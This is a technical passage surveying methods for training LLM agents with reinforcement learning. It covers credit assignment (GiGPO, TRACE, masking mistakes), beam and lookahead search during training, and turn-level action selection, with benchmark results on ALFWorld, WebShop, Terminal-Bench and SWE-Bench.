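GiGPO ranks the right click above the wrong one, whereas GRPO would give them equal credit. But the wrong click still gets positive credit because its attempt succeeded. When the choice is between reading and guessing, a lucky guess still scores as well as a successful reading that takes the same number of turns. GiGPO helps mainly at later turns, where it compares only attempts that reached the same state.

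Feng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using eight attempts per task and three runs per setting. The table gives success rates in percent, and its GiGPO results come from the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value function | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
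| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points without any extra attempts, and its additional calculations took about half a second of each roughly six-minute training step. PPO's value function helped slightly on the larger model, but PPO did much worse than GRPO on the smaller one, which suggests that accurate predictions are hard to learn. GiGPO uses one advantage for whole attempts and another for single actions. Removing either lowered performance, so comparing whole attempts was still useful when single actions also received credit.

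These gains depend on repeated states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once in a group. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Small differences between otherwise identical pages can prevent a match. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states instead of identical ones but leave this to future work.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit without relying on repeated states. Its agents answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents, and the trainer has the correct answers. After each tool call, the trainer gives the full trajectory so far to a frozen copy of the starting model and measures the probability it assigns to the correct answer. That probability should rise when the call finds useful evidence.

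Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. A larger $d_k$ means that the frozen model is further from the answer. The basic credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If the gap starts at 4 and is 2, 2, 1 and 3 after four successive tool calls, the calls' credits are +0.69, 0, +0.69 and −1.10. These add up to log(4/3), or about +0.29. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by adding pointless searches.

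A search may list only a link, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens that link. To give the search some credit for the evidence it led to, TRACE averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, weighting later ones less. It then multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's ordinary advantage. With this averaging, the cancellation is no longer exact. A group in which every attempt fails can still train the policy, because the credit for tool calls doesn't disappear when the returns are equal.

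On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE scored 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 42.6% with a 30-billion-parameter model, while GRPO scored 30.0% and 36.4%. TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the open web. GiGPO scored lower than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, at 27.7% and 33.0%. Search transcripts probably contain few repeated states, which would explain why GiGPO didn't improve on GRPO, but not why it did worse.

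Tao and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Looking too far ahead when assigning extra credit lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 28.9%, and giving the tool-call credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1%. The method needs a short, known answer, so it suits search questions but not most software tasks, where many different programs can be correct.

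*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require a known answer. The method rewards actions in situations that successful attempts tend to visit and penalizes actions in situations typical of failures. The paper proves that the best policy under these step rewards is also best under the original outcome reward. During training, though, a useless action that is common in successful attempts could still look helpful until the comparison with failures corrects the error.

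### Masking mistakes in failed attempts

JetBrains Research assigns credit to individual steps in imitation learning. A second language model reads a complete failed attempt and labels each step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery from a mistake. The model being trained then learns to imitate the attempt, but the loss excludes the mistakes. They stay in the model's context, so it can learn how the agent recovered from them without learning to make them.

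A manual check of 20 failed software-repair attempts suggested that many of their steps were worth recovering. At most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction, and the rest were useful exploration or harmless actions.

In the experiments, a 32-billion-parameter coding model was trained on attempts by a stronger model. The table gives the average share of SWE-Bench Verified tasks solved over seven runs.

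| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failures and 5,000 successes | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures with mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures with mistakes masked | 32.2% |

Imitating failures alone accounted for most of the improvement, because even a failed attempt by a stronger model shows how to use the tools. A model that trains on its own attempts, as in the best-of-N experiments, wouldn't get this benefit. Adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding masked failures raised it by 1.3. But adding the masked failures also doubled the amount of data, so another 5,000 successes might have helped as much or more. The 3.7-point difference between masked and unmasked failures is better evidence that masking helps.

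JetBrains Research masked mistakes only in the failed attempts. A model trained on the successful repair described at the start would therefore still learn to edit the code before reproducing the bug. The labelling model can mark that step as a mistake too, so the same masking could be applied to lucky successes, but this would require one more model call per attempt.

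## Choosing among actions before the attempt is finished

Better credit assignment changes what the policy learns from an attempt without changing the attempt itself. A trainer can also intervene during the attempt, by trying several actions at each turn and continuing only from the ones that look best. In the jammed Sokoban puzzle, such a search could immediately discard the push that makes the puzzle unsolvable and use the remaining turns on a position that can still be solved.

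### Beam search and lookahead

Beam search keeps the few best prefixes at each turn and extends only those. In their main experiments, Djuhera and colleagues keep B = 2 prefixes and try M = 4 actions per turn:

1. The policy proposes four next actions in total for the two prefixes. The prefix with the higher score can get most or all of them.
2. The environment executes each action from a saved copy of the state that its prefix had reached.
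3. A scoring function rates each result, and the trainer adds the rating to the prefix's running total.
4. The trainer keeps the two extended prefixes with the highest totals and drops the others.
5. The search repeats these steps until the turns run out, which leaves two complete attempts.

Eight independent searches supply the 16 attempts per task that the optimizer needs. Each search executes four actions per turn, so a ten-turn task takes 8 × 4 × 10 = 320 actions, the same number as 32 complete attempts. The optimizer still trains on the ordinary task reward, so the score affects only which attempts the optimizer receives.

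For Sokoban, the score is the game's own reward, while FrozenLake and WebShop use the progress scores described earlier. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole lowers the score as much as being five squares further from the goal. In WebShop, a milestone has twice the weight of the text overlap, and choosing a required option or entering checkout also counts as a milestone.

The WebShop score shows why keeping a second prefix can be useful. Suppose the agent has opened the right sneakers. Choosing the colour and clicking "Buy" too early may both count as milestones, so they could score about the same. A search that keeps only one prefix might keep the failed purchase. Keeping both lets the search continue from the page with the colour chosen, and that prefix scores higher once the agent buys.

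Lookahead search builds each of the 16 attempts separately. At every turn, the policy proposes four actions and follows each with up to two more turns. The trainer commits to the action whose short continuation has the highest total score, discards the rest and moves to the next turn. This executes about ten times as many actions as plain sampling. To limit the extra compute, the model writes no reasoning for the trial actions, and a training step takes about 1.7 to 2.1 times the baseline's compute.

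### How good the scorer has to be

The earlier model of fatal mistakes shows how much early selection could gain. Each action is safe with probability 0.8, and one fatal action ruins the attempt. If the policy proposes four independent actions each turn and a perfect scorer always picks a safe one if there is one, a turn fails only when all four are fatal, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. A ten-turn attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9984¹⁰, or 98%, after 40 trial actions. Using the same 40 actions for four complete attempts gives a 37% chance that at least one succeeds.

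With a useless scorer, the chosen action is safe 80% of the time, the same rate as the policy alone, so success stays at 10.7%. The table covers the cases in between. It assumes that the scorer flags some share of the fatal actions and none of the safe ones, and that the trainer chooses at random among the actions not flagged.

| Fatal actions caught | Success over 10 turns |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
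| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 77% |
| All | 98% |

Choosing each action with a scorer that catches half of the fatal actions does worse than making four complete attempts and selecting one with an exact check. The scorer has to catch about 58% to do equally well. Small errors matter because the agent relies on the scorer at every turn rather than once at the end.

A perfect scorer would also cause problems for GRPO. If each attempt had a 98% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group would succeed about 72% of the time, and those groups would provide no training signal. Early selection can therefore have the same problem as the top-16 rule, and an imperfect search may be better for training than a perfect one.

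Random environments are a further concern because the search scores each action by its actual outcome rather than its expected one. Suppose a step beside a hole has a one-in-three chance of ending in it. If all four trial actions are that step and slips are independent, all four end in the hole only once in 81 cases. The search will nearly always keep a trial that avoided the hole, so the step will look much safer in the training data than it is. Djuhera and colleagues don't examine this effect, though their FrozenLake results suggest that it did limited damage.

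### Results on the three environments

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for agents that search during training but not during the test.

| Model and task | Instance filtering | Lookahead | Beam search | Gain from beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Sokoban | 29.0 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5B, FrozenLake | 19.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| 3B, Sokoban | 43.7 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 8.6 |
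| 3B, FrozenLake | 48.7 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 12.0 |
| 3B, WebShop | 70.3 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 15.0 |

These gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Beam search also scored 4.6 to 12 points higher than best-of-N, which executes the same nominal number of actions.

Most of the gain requires no extra sampling. Djuhera and colleagues also ran beam search with two prefixes and a total of two trial actions per turn, the same number of actions as plain sampling. The search can still favor the better prefix by giving it both actions. The 3B model reached 53.1% on Sokoban, 59.5% on FrozenLake and 83.4% on WebShop. Using six trial actions per turn added only 0.3 to 2.5 points.

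### Better scores or earlier choices

On FrozenLake and WebShop, beam search selected earlier than best-of-N. It also had better information, because it used the progress score while best-of-N ranked its attempts by the task reward. Several controls with the 3B model help to separate the effects of these two differences.

| When the trainer selects | Score used | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
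| No selection of attempts | – | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| At the end | Task reward | 51.0 | 73.3 |
| Every turn, beam search | Task reward | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| At the end | Progress | 55.6 | 79.2 |
| Every turn, one prefix kept | Progress | 56.9 | 80.6 |
| Every turn, beam search | Progress | 60.7 | 85.3 |

With the task reward alone, beam search beats best-of-N by only 2.4 and 2.6 points, and neither gap is significant at the 5% level with three runs. Nearly every unfinished attempt in these environments has a reward of zero, so most of the search's choices are between tied attempts.

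Selecting among finished attempts with the progress score, covered earlier, gives more than half of beam search's total gain in both environments. Beam search with the same score adds the remaining 5.1 and 6.1 points, and both differences are significant. Much of the gain therefore comes from better scoring, and a trainer with a good progress score could get that part while still finishing every attempt.

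It is less clear why searching during the attempt adds those last points. In the table, choosing at every turn while keeping one prefix adds 1.3 and 1.4 points over choosing at the end. Keeping several prefixes adds another 3.8 and 4.7 points, which suggests that keeping several matters more than choosing early.

But in a separate set of runs by Djuhera and colleagues, beam search with one prefix and four trial actions scored 59.6% on FrozenLake and 84.5% on WebShop, only about a point below the two-prefix version. The one-prefix row in the table appears to use the same procedure, yet its scores are 2.7 and 3.9 points lower than in these runs. They don't explain the difference. The higher-scoring runs also used twice as many trial actions in total as the two-prefix search, because each search produced one attempt instead of two. With two trial actions per turn, which makes the totals equal,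 one prefix scored 58.9% and 83.6%. Depending on the comparison, the second prefix adds from 1 to 5 points.

### Monte Carlo scoring

Monte Carlo scoring needs no designed progress score, because it gets its ratings from the task reward:

1. The policy proposes an action $a$ after the prefix $h$, and the environment executes it.
2. From the resulting state, the policy plays out $C$ separate continuations to the end of the task.
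3. The action's score is the average final reward of those continuations:

$$\hat S(h,a)=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}R(\tau^{(c)}).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed after taking the action. Given enough continuations, reading a product's description in the earlier example would score about 0.6 and guessing from the picture about 0.4. The score of a single finished attempt can't show this difference. The estimate is noisy when there are few continuations. With four per action, guessing would score higher than reading 17% of the time and tie 23% of the time.

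Beam search with Monte Carlo scores reached 59.1% on FrozenLake and 82.9% on WebShop, 8.1 and 9.6 points above best-of-N. A version that kept only one prefix reached 57.0% and 79.2%. These results are the best evidence that early selection can work well without a designed score.

The methods in this comparison used different amounts of compute. Djuhera and colleagues say that the continuations take additional compute but give no total. If every attempt in a ten-turn task ran to its last turn, one continuation per trial action would require executing 11 times as many actions as plain sampling, and four would require 38 times as many. Best-of-N executed twice as many as plain sampling. More complete attempts might not have closed the gap, but nobody tried best-of-N at anything near that scale.

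Monte Carlo scores are also least informative when the policy is weak. At the WebShop model's initial success rate of 3%, four trial actions with four continuations each would all score zero about 61% of the time, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them.

Two other scores require neither the design work nor the continuations. One is the policy's confidence in its action. The other comes from a value model, trained on attempts generated by the baseline, that predicts success from what the agent has observed so far. The table compares all the scores in beam search.

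| Score used by beam search | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| Policy's confidence | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| Learned value model | 57.6 | 81.4 |
| Monte Carlo | 59.1 | 82.9 |
| Progress | 60.7 | 85.3 |
| Progress with moderate noise | 56.2 | 80.8 |
| Progress with heavy noise | 55.5 | 80.5 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 25% or 50% of the range of scores at each turn. Either amount lowered beam search's result by 4 to 5 points, to about the level that selection at the end had reached with the clean progress score. This fits the fatal-mistake model, in which choosing early loses most of its advantage when the scorer is mediocre. Oddly, though, doubling the noise made little further difference.

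### Comparison with ARPO and GiGPO

ARPO also branches during an attempt, but it uses the branches to explore. In the version Djuhera and colleagues built for their environments, the trainer finds the quarter of turns at which the policy's actions were most uncertain and tries four actions at each. It keeps all the continuations that the budget allows, including bad ones. GiGPO, described earlier, compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, without changing how the attempts are sampled.

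On WebShop, beam search scored 85.3%, compared with 80.2% for GiGPO and 75.2% for ARPO. Beam search also outperformed ARPO when both used the same information. With only the policy's uncertainty as a guide, beam search scored 78.6%. When ARPO used the progress score to decide which continuations to keep, it scored 80.4%, 4.9 points below beam search with that score.

Beam search's lead over GiGPO depends more on which progress score it uses. GiGPO, which uses no progress score, did better on WebShop than beam search guided by the policy's confidence. Beam search with the learned value model was only 1.2 points ahead of GiGPO, which is within the noise. In these environments, better credit assignment helped about as much as early selection with a generic score.

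Combining GiGPO with beam search gave 62.4% on FrozenLake and 87.0% on WebShop, 5.6 and 6.8 points better than GiGPO alone. The combination was only 1.7 points better than beam search alone on each benchmark, and with three runs those smaller gains are not significant.

Further tests used the household tasks in ALFWorld and AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate several simulated apps. Beam search used a learned value model in both. The table gives success rates in percent.

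| Method | ALFWorld, 3B | AppWorld, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance filtering | 69.8 | 20.4 | 79.4 | 28.7 |
| ARPO | 74.6 | 23.6 | 84.1 | 32.1 |
| GiGPO | 78.3 | 25.2 | 89.3 | 34.8 |
| Beam search | 84.7 | 31.5 | 92.1 | 40.6 |

Beam search had a larger lead here than it did with a learned score on WebShop, so the designed score isn't essential. But no run applied the value model at the end of each attempt, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from searching early.

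### Training time and saved states

Beam search, like best-of-N, needs fewer but longer training steps than the baseline. With beam search, the 3B model converged in 90 steps instead of 180 on Sokoban, 100 instead of 170 on FrozenLake, and 50 instead of 85 on WebShop. Total training time changed little on the two games, rising from 1.99 to 2.05 hours on Sokoban and falling from 1.57 to 1.45 on FrozenLake. On WebShop it rose by 41%, from 5.31 to 7.47 hours. Best-of-N took longer than beam search on both games and slightly less time on WebShop.

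Beam search discards its weaker branches before the update, so it trains on fewer of them. Methods that train on every branch or every prefix can make the update the slow part of training. Yu and colleagues found that the update took up to 58% of training time under such methods, and on WebShop it took over five times as long as with independent attempts.

Like PATR, beam search needs saved states. For AppWorld, Djuhera and colleagues had to save the contents of every app's database and the state of the agent's code interpreter at each branch. They treat saving states as a requirement of the method. This requirement rules out training on live websites or other systems where an action has lasting effects.

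### Very wide beams

Searching harder eventually hurts performance. On FrozenLake, Djuhera and colleagues increased the number of prefixes while trying twice as many actions as prefixes. They also estimated the per-turn KL divergence between the search's choices and the policy's probabilities for the same trial actions.

| Prefixes kept | Independent searches per task | KL divergence per turn | Success rate |
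|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.02 | 60.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 61.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.14 | 60.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.31 | 53.8% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.48 | 45.1% |

With 30 prefixes, the agent did worse than with instance filtering alone, although the search executed almost four times as many actions. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the selected attempts had moved too far from the policy for the agent to learn from them through clipped updates.

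That may be right, but the number of independent searches also changed. With 20 or 30 prefixes, all 16 attempts come from a single search and are likely to share much of their history. The trainer also keeps only the top 16 of the 20 or 30 finished attempts, which removes more of the failures. Either change could leave GRPO with groups of nearly identical results. Performance drops exactly when the number of searches falls from two to one, so we can't tell from this experiment which cause matters.

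The divergence figures are also hard to interpret on their own, and their upward trend is more informative than their values. If a search kept two of four different, equally likely actions, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. The reported average of 0.02 is far lower, so either the trial actions were mostly duplicates or the calculation used a softer measure of selection.

### Choosing an action before executing it

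A system doesn't need saved states if it chooses among proposed actions before executing any of them. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a way to improve an agent without training it. At each turn, one language model, the generator, proposes N actions. A second model, the selector, reads the history and the proposals and picks one action, and the environment executes only that one. This would work even on a user's own computer, where running 32 complete attempts isn't an option. But the selector has to predict what each action will do.

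They prove a condition under which selection can't make the agent worse. Let $\pi$ be the generator's policy and $\pi_N$ the policy that results from selecting among its N proposals. The expected return of $\pi_N$ is at least as high as that of $\pi$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_N},\;a\sim\pi_N(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\ge 0.$$

Here $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$ if the generator acts alone afterwards, and $d^{\pi_N}$ describes how often the agent reaches each situation when the selector chooses its actions. The selector can therefore make some mistakes and still raise the success rate, as long as its choices are better than the generator's on average across the situations the agent reaches. In the sneaker example, reading has an advantage of +0.1 and guessing −0.1. If selection raises the share of reading from 50% to 60%, the average advantage is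 +0.02, and the success rate rises from 50% to 52%.

The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, with four attempts at each task. The generators were K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. Two other open-weight models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were the selectors. The pass rates in the table are averages over both selectors.

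| Generator | Proposals per turn | Pass rate | Turns per attempt | Output tokens, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Selection improved both generators and cut the number of turns by roughly 40 to 50%. The number of turns fell partly because the selectors favoured actions that chained several commands together. They also favoured editing and testing over further reading, and avoided repeating commands that had already failed.

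The two generators improved for different reasons. With eight proposals, Qwen3.6 submitted wrong solutions in 34.6% of attempts, down from 44.9%. K2-Horizon, the stronger model, submitted about as many wrong solutions as before but rarely ran out of context any more, so selection helped it mostly by keeping attempts from running too long.

The main limitation is that both selectors are much better agents than the generators. Bhandari and colleagues cite pass rates above 80% for both on the same benchmark, so a user who can afford the selector would probably do better to let it do the task. The results show that the generators often propose a better action than the one they would have taken, but not that an agent can pick out that action without help.

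Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, tested this directly. Their generator, a 9-billion-parameter model called TMAX, solved 50.0% of the tasks in a lighter version of the benchmark. With eight proposals per turn, the result depended almost entirely on who chose and how:

| Selector | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Same model, all eight proposals at once | 51.0% |
| Same model, comparing pairs | 54.8% |
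| Same model, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all eight proposals at once | 68.0% |

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to choose among proposals gained 18 points, compared with 1 point when the generator judged the same kind of proposals all at once. Comparing pairs helped, but comparing every pair of eight proposals takes 28 calls per turn instead of the single call needed to judge them together. When the trained selector still disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol, about two thirds of its clear errors were about what a command would do or whether it would run. Beam search avoids those errors by executing each action and checking the result.

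Selecting actions also worked well in combination with selecting complete attempts. Choosing the best of three complete attempts raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 55.1%, and adding the trained action selector raised it to 66.3%. Choosing among seven complete attempts without action selection gave 59.2% and used more tokens. When Kang and colleagues used the generator itself to judge complete attempts, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38.8% to 34.7%. Selecting among complete attempts also needs a good scorer when the environment doesn't provide an exact check.

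### Software repair

Running the environment is expensive in software repair, which makes early selection attractive there. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, estimate the cost as follows. Let $T$ be the number of turns, $c_\pi$ the cost of proposing an action, $c_{\text{env}}$ the cost of executing it, $c_g$ the cost of scoring a proposal and $c_v$ the cost of scoring a finished attempt. Running N complete attempts costs about

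$$N\,T\,(c_\pi+c_{\text{env}})+N\,c_v,$$

while scoring $K$ proposals per turn and executing one costs about

$$T\,(K\,c_\pi+K\,c_g+c_{\text{env}}).$$

Early selection runs the environment once per turn instead of N times, so it uses fewer resources whenever executing an action takes far more of them than proposing and scoring candidates.

Their scorer compares the agent's work with a list of criteria written for each task, such as which files it should change. On SWE-Bench Verified, it produced these results:

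| Model | Method | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Environment executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | One attempt | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B | Select among complete attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B | Select at every turn | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B | One attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B | Select among complete attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B | Select at every turn | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

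The two selection methods solved nearly the same number of tasks, since a lead of 1.3 points is six or seven tasks out of 500. But selecting at every turn took a little over half the time and a third of the environment executions.

Han and colleagues also used selection at every turn to prepare training data. Stronger models proposed several actions at each step of a repair, and a checker with access to the relevant tests and the location of the fix kept the best one. Another pass deleted steps that made no difference to the result. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.8% when trained to imitate these attempts, compared with 33.6% when trained to imitate ordinary successful ones. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 59.2% and 56.4%. Both models also used over 20% fewer tokens. The checker's extra information and the deleted steps probably account for some of these gains,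 and the attempts came from stronger models, so the result only indirectly supports searching with an agent's own actions.
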